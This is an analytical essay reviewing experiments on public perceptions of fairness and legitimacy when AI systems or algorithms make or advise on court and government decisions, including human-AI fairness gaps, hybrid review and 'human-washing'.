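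People could see a bail decision as either a forecast or a moral act. If a defendant's neighbour sees it as a forecast, she may care no more about who makes it than about who writes a weather report. If she sees jailing someone as a moral act, she may want a magistrate who can feel how serious it is and who will have to face the defendant's family in town.

### From advice to commands

Neither Appiah nor GPT-4 can make anyone take their advice. Readers who admire an answer often simply agree with it, and agreement was one of the measures on which GPT-4 led by the most in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues. Unlike people under a command, no participant in these studies had to live with a judgment they thought was wrong.

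People who admire an AI's judgement might stop when it gives a verdict they disagree with. The three experiments in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that people's trust in an AI's verdict depended on whether it fitted their own moral and political values, about as much as on their general attitude to AI. People who call an AI wise because it shares their views have not accepted its authority to overrule those views.

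Much of people's admiration was for GPT-4's explanations. Every answer that Aharoni's participants read gave reasons why an act was or wasn't wrong. The bail algorithm gives none, so praise for GPT-4's reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to it. Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation without reasons was just as persuasive as one with them, but people may want reasons when the recommendation is to jail them.

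People can also have many advisers. The religious Americans in Zheng's surveys appeared to consult chatbots alongside friends, family and clergy, and they could ignore any of them. To accept a chatbot as an authority in Raz's sense, they would have to stop weighing its view against the others. Polls about trust in chatbots don't measure whether people would do this either.

People usually ask AI for advice about their own problems, but a man jailed by an AI did not ask for its judgment. If his neighbour consults a chatbot about her marriage and finds its advice wise, she has learned something about its value to her, but she has not agreed on his behalf that it may jail him.

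Respect for an AI's advice could still lead indirectly to people obeying it. Suppose a magistrate asks a chatbot whether to detain a man, finds the answer good enough, and signs the order. The chatbot only gave advice, which the magistrate was free to reject, but the man still goes to jail and may never learn that a machine was involved.

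## Experiments on AI judges

Several groups of researchers have asked people how fair a court would be if a machine decided cases alone. This differs from a court where a magistrate signs whatever a chatbot suggests, because the magistrate still formally decides.

One reason to expect people to object to AI judges comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought that courts are distinctive because the parties take part in the decision by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, a defendant who speaks to one is not taking part in the decision. But psychologists have found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know the rules make no sense there. For example, they rate a computer more favorably when that computer asks for the rating. So people might value a hearing before a machine whether or not it understands them.

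Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two large vignette experiments.

### Three cases that John Smith loses

In September 2020, researchers randomly assigned 1,710 American adults to read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. They chose the sample to resemble the national population. In the first story, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he thinks the lens is smudged. In the second, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail. In the third, he has robbed a bank and waved a gun at a teller, who died of a heart attack, and he asks for a light sentence for manslaughter. John always loses, getting no refund in the first story, no bail in the second and the maximum sentence in the third.

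The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of decision-maker as highly competent. In the bail case, the human judges were very experienced and the algorithm used advanced machine learning. Both could predict whether defendants would flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy".

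At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. In the interpretable version, the algorithm followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had counted. In the other version, participants read that the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms. Neither version included a statement of reasons addressed to John, which due process usually requires.

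Participants rated their agreement that the procedure was fair on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human, a difference Chen and colleagues call the human–AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points, and interpretable reasoning raised them by 0.305.

The researchers expected the gap to be wider for a prison sentence than for a camera refund, since ten years of John's life were at stake and the judge had to weigh his blame. They found no significant difference, though the gaps were in the expected order, at 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. With fewer than 600 people per case, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it is weak evidence that people care no more about who sends someone to prison than about who settles a dispute over a camera.

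### What a hearing before a machine is worth

The hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.47 points and the algorithm's by only 0.13, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference was real, people saw very little value in a hearing before an algorithm, as Fuller's view would suggest.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the bail case in March 2021 with 5,086 new participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The average fairness ratings were as follows.

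| Who decides | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| A human judge | 4.592 | 4.947 |
| An algorithm | 4.076 | 4.302 |

The hearing now added 0.355 points for the human judge and 0.226 for the algorithm, a difference that was not significant. People seem to value a hearing before a machine, though perhaps a little less than one before a human judge. About a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether John had had a hearing, so the figures probably understate how much the hearing mattered to those who noticed.

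Like the algorithm in the invented bail case, this one was very accurate and could keep a man in jail. People still rated it lower when it held no hearing, so describing it as highly accurate did not fully make up for the missing hearing. Because Chen and colleagues never described a mediocre algorithm, their experiment can't show whether the hearing would have mattered more if the algorithm had been wrong more often.

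The loss was also modest. Without a hearing, the algorithm's average rating was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, which suggests that opinion was divided rather than hostile. All participants read that some defendants get a hearing and others do not, so those who learned that John had no hearing may have objected partly because he missed something other people got. A system that never held hearings might lose less support because it would treat everyone the same, or more if people found the policy outrageous.

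### Algorithmic offsetting

In the second study, an algorithm scored 0.578 points less than a human on average. A hearing added 0.287 points, and interpretable reasoning added 0.295. Together, these almost exactly cancel out:

−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = +0.004

An algorithm that holds a hearing and reasons in a way people can follow should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. The calculation assumes that the effects are additive, so that a hearing raises perceived fairness by the same amount whoever decides and however clear the reasoning is. The researchers also directly compared the groups who rated these two judges, without that assumption, and found no significant difference. With only about 630 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.2 points.

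This comparison favors the algorithm, because a judge who hears nobody and gives unclear reasoning is a poor judge. If both the judge and the algorithm provide a hearing and clear reasoning, the algorithm again scores lower. By the same arithmetic, an algorithm that offers neither safeguard, like the one in the invented bail case, would score about 1.16 points lower than a judge who offers both.

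Chen and colleagues reply that many human decisions involve no hearing, often because hearings are expensive. If a machine could hold them cheaply, people might get a hearing where they now get none. They also recognise that clear reasoning helps people game the system. If an algorithm gave drivers of flashy cars heavier fines, a reckless driver who knew this might paint her red car black instead of slowing down.

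Chen and colleagues acknowledge that offsetting could also become a way to pacify people, through long hearings that never affect the result or false but soothing explanations. Their participants knew only that a hearing had taken place and that the algorithm took account of what John said. A real defendant would have to trust that the algorithm had taken their words into account.

### Why the machine scored lower

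Participants also answered four questions whose answers might explain the gap. They estimated what percentage of the time the decision-maker was right. They also said whether they thought it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to put his case.

Chen and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose people think algorithms make more mistakes than judges, and that a court that makes more mistakes is less fair. Replacing the judge with an algorithm would then lower their fairness rating by lowering their estimate of accuracy. If this were the only way the replacement affected fairness ratings, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would also think them equally fair.

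The total gap in this analysis was 0.594 points.

| Belief about the decision | Points of the gap it carried | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker is usually right | 0.174 | 29.3% |
| It considered all the relevant facts | 0.162 | 27.3% |
| It understood John's perspective | 0.071 | 12.0% |
| John felt able to put his case | 0.012 | 2.0% |

Voice mattered, since a hearing improved the ratings of both humans and algorithms. The 2% figure for voice means only that people rarely rated the algorithm lower because they thought it had given John less of a chance to speak.

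Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap depends more on "hard" factors, such as accuracy, than on human qualities that a machine might never have. They think the gap could shrink or even reverse once people can see that algorithms make better decisions. This is some of the best evidence that people might come to accept a machine for its good judgement.

The same results support a more pessimistic reading. Participants thought the algorithm was less accurate than the judge, even though the vignette had just described both as highly accurate in the same words. A public record of correct decisions might persuade them otherwise. But even if everyone came to think the two were equally accurate, about 0.42 points of the 0.59-point fairness gap would remain. To close the whole gap through accuracy alone, people would have to think the algorithm was more accurate than the judge by about 2.4 times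 the margin by which they now think it is less accurate. This assumes that each extra point of perceived accuracy raises the fairness rating by the same amount.

All of these figures depend on assumptions that the experiment could not check. The researchers randomly assigned the judge or the algorithm, but they could not randomly assign people's beliefs about accuracy. They had to assume that, after adjusting for each person's trust in legal authorities, nothing else influenced both those beliefs and the fairness ratings, which they call a strong assumption. For example, someone who dislikes computers might call an algorithm both unfair and inaccurate, without either opinion causing the other. The researchers also assumed that if a belief matters more for one kind of decision-maker than for the other, the difference is the same for everybody. Finally, the four beliefs may affect one another,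 so adding up their shares could count part of the gap twice.

The order of the questions is another problem. Participants rated the procedure's fairness before they estimated its accuracy, so some may have picked a low accuracy figure to match an opinion they had already given. Telling some participants that the algorithm is right 70% of the time and others 95% would be a better test.

### Language models as judges

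Both of these experiments predate ChatGPT, when few people had seen a computer discuss a legal argument. Later systems give people more reason to think that a machine can judge well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had, but sympathy influenced the judges.

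*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up based on a different case, found that the language model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so its performance is better read as a minimum than as an upper limit.

If people care only about whether a judge applies the law correctly, these results should impress them. But they might also think that the judges were right to let sympathy count, or that a good judge knows when a rule leads to a bad result. In that case, a perfect record of following rules would show that the machine was impartial but not that it had moral insight, and it could even make the machine seem less wise.

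According to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), a study found that AI judges can be "very persuadable". A defendant who spoke to such a judge might therefore have a chance of changing the decision, unlike Lind's students, who commented on a decision that was already final. But a skilled prosecutor could also persuade the judge. Such a hearing could make people feel that they had more influence while making the decisions worse.

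### When a human signs the decision

Courts that use AI mostly use it to advise a judge. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal justice, focuses on risk assessment in decisions about pretrial detention, sentencing and parole, and how judges interact with these tools. The first two experiments did not address how much a human has to do in such arrangements before people stop objecting to the machine.

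*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. They again used sentencing, bail and arbitration cases, and added a hybrid procedure in which a human considers the algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. The hybrid procedure removed the fairness gap, even when the human gave the recommendation very little scrutiny.

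According to the abstract of an earlier version, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the researchers varied whether the human judge carried out a thorough or a brief review, both in the hybrid court and in a court with no algorithm. Even a brief review closed the gap completely.

This allows what Chen and colleagues call human-washing, in which nominal human review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose the magistrate in the bail case glances at the algorithm's answer and signs. The town may think the procedure is as fair as an ordinary court. But if she never overrules the algorithm, the man is as likely to be jailed by mistake as he would be without her review. He still doesn't know why he is in jail, and nobody has heard about his brother's plane ticket.

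People may have some reason to care about a brief review. The town can blame a magistrate who signs an order, and she might catch an absurd mistake even in a quick look. An identifiable official is also one of the safeguards the man originally lacked. But if people value her because they assume she will check the algorithm's work, their opinion rests on a false belief about the court. MacCoun suggested that researchers look for this kind of mistake.

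Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, obtained similar results in a smaller online experiment. Their 264 participants evaluated a legal decision after reading that it came from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. They rated the AI's decision significantly lower for procedural fairness and for interactional fairness, which concerns how well an authority treats the people it deals with, but rated the hybrid decision much like the human one. The experiment could have missed a small difference between human and hybrid judges because each group had so few people, but its results are useful because they come from a separate team.

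### A judge who relies on AI entirely

People sometimes think less of a judge who uses AI. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,800 Americans, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, an AI tool alone, or both.

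| How the judge decides | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Procedural justice (1 to 5) | Words chosen to describe the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

The last column scores the words participants picked from a list, adding a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracting one for each negative word, such as "biased". All the differences between rows are statistically significant. The drop in legitimacy may look small because most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general, and one short story is unlikely to change someone's opinion of a whole profession. The words described the judge in the story, and the judge who relied on AI alone scored much lower.

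These participants penalised even a judge who combined AI with expertise, whereas participants in the 2026 experiments did not penalise the hybrid procedure. Ric Simmons also found in a 2018 study that people were sceptical of judges who used predictive algorithms. The results may differ partly because Fine and colleagues measured opinions of judges, and people may think less of a judge who needs help while still regarding the procedure as fair.

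The judge who relied on AI completely is the more interesting case, because a judge whose review is empty also leaves the decision to the AI. People seem to tolerate a judge who briefly reviews the algorithm's recommendation, but not one who openly hands over the decision. If so, human-washing works only while the public believes that the judge still makes the decisions. A court might lose much of the benefit once a journalist reported that its magistrates had approved every recommendation for a year. Researchers could test this by telling participants how often the judge overrules the algorithm.

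Fine and colleagues also found that participants trusted AI tools more when they thought judges trusted the tools, and that this relationship was stronger among Black participants than among White participants. Because the researchers didn't randomly vary the judge's trust, this could mean either that a judge's endorsement is persuasive or that people who trust AI assume others do too.

### People who distrust the human judge

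How much it helps to add a human depends on what people think of that human. In the 2026 experiments, review by a judge closed the gap among White and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. In the earlier abstract, the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, but still present.

Both results make sense if many Black Americans start with less confidence in judges. Fine and colleagues cite Pew survey data in which 84% of Black adults said courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone with that opinion loses less when an algorithm replaces the judge, and gains less when a judge checks the algorithm. This is plausible, but it does not explain why political views matter too.

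*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. In the experiment by Fine and colleagues, Black participants gave somewhat higher legitimacy ratings than the other groups across the experiment as a whole, which Fine and colleagues suggest reflects more openness to AI. The ratings are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly by race.

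So some of the support for AI judges may come from dissatisfaction with human ones. For example, the man in the bail case might choose the algorithm to avoid Magistrate Smith.

### Losing one's own case

The people who read about John Smith don't know him, so their responses reflect how the public would see his case more than how a defendant would. Research on human courts suggests that people who lose their cases care most about procedure.

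*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by researchers in Dublin in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some got an explanation of how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the system, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation.

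An intention to appeal is closer to behaviour than a fairness rating is. Explanations weakened that intention, but people still leaned towards appealing, so they hadn't simply accepted the decision. The weaker intention could also do harm, because the explanations gave participants no proof that the ruling was right. If an explanation discourages appeals against bad decisions as much as against good ones, more mistakes will go uncorrected.

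The Dublin researchers report that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This is compatible with the finding that human qualities explain little of the fairness gap, because that finding concerns why people rate a machine below a judge, not why an explanation helps. People may think that a machine is less accurate than a judge and also feel respected when a court explains itself. Individual reasons also help in government offices, where *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that they largely closed the gap for automated decisions.

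An unfavourable decision can even seem fairer when it comes from an AI than from a person. *For Me or Against Me?* describes a hiring experiment in which participants rated the fairness of decisions about themselves made by a human resources manager or an AI system. An unfavourable decision lowered the fairness rating by 2.35 points when the manager made it, but by only 1.51 when the AI did. Rejected participants rated the AI as significantly fairer than the manager. When the decision was favourable, the ratings did not differ significantly.

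This result is the reverse of what happened with John Smith. People may find it less insulting when a machine turns them down, or they may suspect a human manager of having something against them. The result is a good reason to doubt that strangers' opinions of John's case reveal how he would feel about it. But it is a poor basis for predicting how prisoners would feel about an algorithm, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere and a prisoner cannot leave.

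### From a fairness rating to a duty to obey

Chen and colleagues did not ask whether John ought to obey the decision. Based on Tyler's research, they suggest that people may be less willing to follow the law if robot judges seem unfair. But the studies of human authorities found only a weak direct relationship between perceived fairness and compliance, so a half-point gap on a fairness scale might lead to some disobedience or none.

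The vignettes also implied that the algorithm was already authorised. Participants in the bail case read that an algorithm makes these decisions in John's state, so they could reasonably assume that a legislature or a court had put it in charge. Their ratings therefore do not show whether people think that accuracy could give an algorithm the right to make such decisions. The experiments did not vary whether John could appeal, so they leave open how people would judge a system whose decisions nobody could overturn.

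Most of this research is American, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may not apply to other countries. People elsewhere may expect different things from a court or have more faith in computers. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports that 958 Dutch people in an experiment rated automated decision-making as more useful than human experts in important judicial decisions. Usefulness is different from fairness, so this does not contradict the American results. But the fairness gap between machines and judges also depends on what people think of their judges, so it could be very different in a country with corrupt judges, even if people there thought no better of machines.

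## Experiments on AI in government agencies and policymaking

Government agencies have also handed decisions to algorithms. Idaho relied on one to cut disability benefits, and Houston used one to determine teachers' promotions, bonuses and jobs. Waldman and Martin, who mention both cases in their 2022 study, asked people directly whether such decisions are legitimate, while most of the courtroom experiments measured only perceived fairness. They also varied how often the decision-maker was wrong and what safeguards it had, so their results allow a rough comparison between the effects of accuracy and procedure.

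### What supervision is worth

Each participant rated thirty short descriptions of government decisions about which potholes to fix, which schools get state funds, which neighbourhoods the police patrol, which services a patient gets from public health insurance, and which prisoners get parole. A computer program made the decisions in the descriptions that 294 Americans read, and a group of people made them in those that another 305 read.

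The descriptions gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. When a program made the decision, they also stated whether the agency told citizens about the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither. Participants then used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate". The programs received the following average ratings.

| Description of the program | Average legitimacy |
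|---|---|
| A professional oversees it | 8.94 |
| The agency tells citizens about it | −3.86 |
| The agency does neither | −26.39 |
| It is wrong 10% of the time | 17.74 |
| It is wrong 20% of the time | −0.08 |
| It is wrong 30% of the time | −9.23 |
| It is wrong 40% of the time | −19.65 |
| It is wrong 50% of the time | −25.61 |

With everything else held constant, adding a supervisor to a program that had neither safeguard raised its rating by about 34 points. Each extra ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.8 points, so supervision raised it about as much as cutting the error rate by thirty percentage points would. By this arithmetic, people would rate a supervised program that was wrong 40% of the time as slightly more legitimate than an unsupervised one that was wrong 10% of the time.

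People put great weight on supervision, but the same figures suggest that a large enough gain in accuracy could make up for its absence. They may even understate how much accuracy matters in a very good system, since cutting the error rate from 50% to 40% raised the average rating by only 6 points, while cutting it from 20% to 10% raised it by nearly 18. None of the programs that participants rated was as accurate as the bail algorithm.

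Waldman and Martin report only the average effects of supervision and of errors, so their results can't show whether supervision matters less to people when a program is more accurate. They expected supervision to help least in the decisions with the highest stakes, but it helped most there. Having a supervisor instead of only a notice added 19 points to the rating for parole and 2 points for potholes, and the increase for potholes was not significant. Programs that decided on parole had the lowest average rating (−13.5), but when a professional oversaw the program, the type of decision no longer made a significant difference. If bail is like parole, it is the kind of decision where people most want a human involved.

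Supervision still falls far short of due process, since none of the safeguards gave a prisoner a hearing, reasons or a way to object. The description of a program with no safeguards also included an explicit statement that the agency neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which few agencies would publicize. The descriptions of human decisions included no such statement. This makes the average for human decisions (−8.72) hard to interpret, though it was higher than for programs without safeguards and lower than for supervised ones. Waldman and Martin also acknowledge that participants may have understood "legitimate" in different ways. Some may have meant that the decision was lawful or sensible, without thinking that anyone had a duty to accept it.

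People were more forgiving of programs than of humans. When the error rate rose by ten percentage points, human decision-makers lost 14.8 points and programs lost 10.8. Humans lost 22.8 points for basing decisions on people's browsing history, while programs lost 8.3. This doesn't look like charismatic authority, which Weber expected to collapse after repeated failure. But reading an error rate in a sentence is much less vivid than reading a news story about someone the program wrongly kept in prison.

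### Appeals and unacceptable grounds

The same researchers ran nine similar surveys about companies. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) found that notices and impact statements, which describe a system's likely effects, did not generally make a company's algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. The results may differ from the government study because participants in that study compared a notice with an agency that admitted to having no safeguards at all, which would make almost any notice look good. Even so, programs with only a notice had a negative average rating.

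An appeal process did help when a company's decision had a bad outcome. This is useful evidence that people value appeals against algorithms, because the courtroom experiments did not vary whether a defendant could appeal. It also fits research on human authorities, which found that people care most about procedure when they dislike the result.

But most of these gains disappeared when the algorithm used an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as the day of the week or a person's race. Neither a good outcome nor an appeal process could make up for this. People seem to care about what a decision-maker is allowed to consider, as well as how often it is right. So if the bail algorithm predicted better because it took race into account, they might still regard its decisions as less legitimate.

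### How much a human has to do

Human "oversight" of AI could mean anything from checking every case to reading a monthly summary. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, an experiment at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Germany, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) specified what the human would do. They recruited 1,598 Americans online and had each read about three government decisions.

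In one scenario, the police consider searching everyone in a small area where they expect violent assaults. In another, a school board admits students according to their chances of graduating. In the third, an immigration officer sends refugees to places where they are likely to find work. The police case is the closest to the bail case, since the people searched have not agreed to it. When the algorithm decided alone, it ordered the searches and the officer could not overrule it.

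Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, without learning the result in any particular case.

| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| A human who uses an algorithm and always analyses the case too | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| A human who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
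| An algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

People liked the combination of an algorithm and a diligent official best, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. The algorithm alone came last, but on average it scored only about a quarter of a point below the human alone and was still above the middle of the scale. People objected less than one might expect to a machine that orders body searches.

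Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone, even though they rated the two about equally accurate (4.83 for the algorithm and 4.90 for the human, out of 7), so perceived accuracy did not explain the gap. In the large bail experiment, doubts about accuracy did explain part of the fairness gap, perhaps because people doubt a machine's ability to judge one defendant more than its ability to spot dangerous streets. The Max Planck result supports the prediction that people can think a machine judges as well as a human and still object to it deciding alone. However, the objection was mild, and participants were not told that the algorithm was much better than a human.

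Across the three cases, participants did not consider an official who usually relied on the algorithm significantly less fair than one who worked without it. The school case was an exception, with participants rating a board that usually followed the algorithm as significantly less fair than one that decided without it. The overall result complicates the idea that human-washing depends on hiding how little the human does, because participants knew that the decision usually rested on the algorithm alone. In the courtroom experiments, by contrast, people thought less of a judge who relied entirely on AI. The official in the Max Planck experiment could always overrule the algorithm and sometimes analysed a case, so people may be satisfied as long as someone could step in.

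Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants whether they would want the procedure used if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it used for the public. The answers were similar. The man in the bail case and his neighbour might still disagree about the algorithm, because the man already knows that he is in jail, whereas participants were imagining a procedure that might treat them well or badly.

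### Reasons for one person's case

In a 2024 experiment, Henning and Langenbach tested several kinds of reasons and found that individual reasons narrowed the fairness gap. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population in age, gender and education. The participants read official letters about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who had applied for a master's degree. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

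The letters also differed in what they said about the decision. In the daycare case, some only told the mother that there was no place for her child. Others added that the office had followed "the applicable regulations", or listed the general criteria. The most detailed letters gave the criteria and applied them to her case, explaining either that the centres she had chosen were full or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

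The following table shows how much each addition raised the fairness rating, on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| What the letter added | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria and what caused the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

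When no reasons were given, automated decisions scored 0.58 points lower than human ones. Individual reasons reduced the difference to about 0.2 points, which was still statistically significant for the mother but not for the asylum seeker or the student. In these cases, having reasons mattered more to people than having a human decide, since an automated decision with an explanation of what caused the result scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no explanation.

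It is less clear why giving reasons helped. Henning and Langenbach asked separately whether the decision was fair and whether the office had treated the applicant appropriately, but the answers were so closely correlated (0.88) that participants hardly seem to have distinguished between the two questions. They may have appreciated that the office explained itself, or the explanation may have convinced them that the refusal was right. A full daycare centre is a good reason to turn a child away, and a similar letter might do little to make a decision seem fair if the reason were weak.

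Complex algorithms make it harder to write a good letter explaining a decision. A result based on hundreds of pieces of data may have no single cause, so computer scientists often suggest telling people what would have changed it. Henning and Langenbach point out that such a statement can be useless if it concerns something a person cannot change, and legally awkward if it is honest. Telling the man in the bail case that he would have been released had he lived in another neighbourhood might make him angrier.

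The mention of regulations is also troubling, because it made both human and automated decisions seem fairer without giving applicants any information about their cases. An office is supposed to follow the regulations anyway. An agency could raise its fairness ratings slightly by adding a sentence that nobody could use to challenge a mistake.

### Officials and citizens in Finland

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, but officials decide whether to adopt an automated system and how far to follow it. Weber thought that the beliefs of a ruler's staff could matter more than those of the people ruled. In *Algorithmic Governance*, Hillo, Vento and Erkkila (2025) asked 842 senior Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens the same questions in experiments on automated decisions in child protection.

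The researchers varied whether the algorithm was transparent and whether a human had discretion over the decision. Transparency and human discretion each raised perceived legitimacy among citizens and administrators, with larger effects among administrators. In *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper about the citizen survey, the researchers had expected citizens to care more than administrators about disclosure of the algorithm, because the public associates openness with good government.

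The result suggests that officials may object to an opaque system before the public does. Administrators know how much discretion child protection involves, and they may want to protect their own role in it. Their objections could be an important safeguard, because citizens might never learn that a system was opaque. However, the conference paper describes the decisions as assessments of a family's needs, and people might want much more from a procedure that could take a child away.

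### Who should set the budget?

Decisions about a whole society raise a further problem, because people disagree about what the government should achieve. Waldman and Martin built on an earlier experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich on this kind of decision. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich asked 572 members of a German online panel about the European Union's annual budget. Each participant read that EU politicians set the budget, that an AI system set it alone, or that politicians adopted a budget the AI had proposed.

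Starke and Lünich divided legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy is about whether citizens can take part in a decision and influence it. Process legitimacy, which political scientists often call throughput legitimacy, is about what happens between the citizens' input and the decision. Starke and Lünich measured it by asking participants whether the procedure was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. They measured output legitimacy, which is about results, by asking whether the decision would achieve its goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether participants accepted and agreed with it.

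Dividing legitimacy into input, process and output is useful because a government can be strong in one and weak in another. Many scholars think the EU gives citizens little influence and has to justify itself mainly by its results. The case for an AI system with excellent judgement would also rest mainly on its results. Starke and Lünich therefore expected the AI to do worse than politicians on input and process but better on output.

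The table shows how far each arrangement differed from politicians alone, on a five-point scale.

| Part of legitimacy | Politicians adopt the AI's proposal | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Process | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Output: achieving its goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Output: accepting the decision | Almost no difference | −0.35 |

Participants rated the AI deciding alone below politicians on every measure, including output legitimacy. They all saw the same budget pie chart, so they liked an identical decision less when a machine had made it, even though the description said that the AI used all available data to deliver optimal results. Politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on input legitimacy, and participants thought the AI gave citizens even less influence.

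This counts against the idea that people will happily give up a say in return for better results. But the participants did not believe that the AI would get better results, so the experiment can't show how people who did believe this would respond. Calling a budget "optimal" also raises the question of whose goals it serves, which better forecasts would not answer. The participants were volunteers, a higher proportion of them were university graduates than in the general population, and in 2019 they had no experience of anything like current AI systems.

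People rated the hybrid arrangement, in which politicians approve the AI's budget, about as highly as politicians alone on process and output. They rated it lower on input, so the politicians' approval did not fully reassure them about their own influence. Experiments that measure only fairness would miss this difference.

### When people lose a vote

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people who don't get what they want from a collective decision are still willing to accept the result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help secure this consent. The 181 American participants voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against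 them.

Before voting, about half of the participants talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, the researchers randomly chose who would see an interactive display of other people's predicted views, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. A language model had predicted those views from the interviews.

The display raised people's trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical difference between participants) and their understanding of how the group had reached them by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to abide by the decisions, the measure closest to a sense of obligation, was smaller (0.34) and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

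The interview is more relevant to the bail case because it resembles a hearing before a machine. It made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard, but it did not significantly increase their trust in the decisions or their willingness to abide by them. The display also raised trust less among people who had taken the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those participants felt more invested in the process and reacted worse when they lost. One interviewed participant said, "When it went my way... they must have listened", but would not feel heard after a defeat.

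Feeling heard by an AI may not be enough to make people accept losing, even though the students in Lind's study valued speaking when it changed nothing. But the AI experiment had fewer than fifty people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The researchers needed every participant to lose so that they could study losers, so they selected which profiles each person saw to make average support match the planned result. Someone who favoured a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. A few participants suspected that the percentages were not real, but on average the display made people trust the decisions more. This is worrying because a government could use the same technique to make a decision look more popular than it was.

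In this experiment, AI interviewed people and presented their views, and the result supposedly came from a majority vote. The participants who accepted the result were therefore deferring to what they thought other people wanted, not to the AI's judgment.

### Preferring the camera to the officer

Some studies find that people consider algorithms fairer than human decision-makers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite several from 2020 and 2021. Students thought an algorithm would be fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. Public employees thought algorithms were fairer than humans for simple tasks, but not for complex ones that are hard to quantify. In another study, people judged algorithms fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, the reverse of what Waldman and Martin's results would suggest. In a representative survey of 958 Dutch adults reported in *Who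 is the fairest of them all?*, most assumed that automated systems were fairer than human decision-makers.

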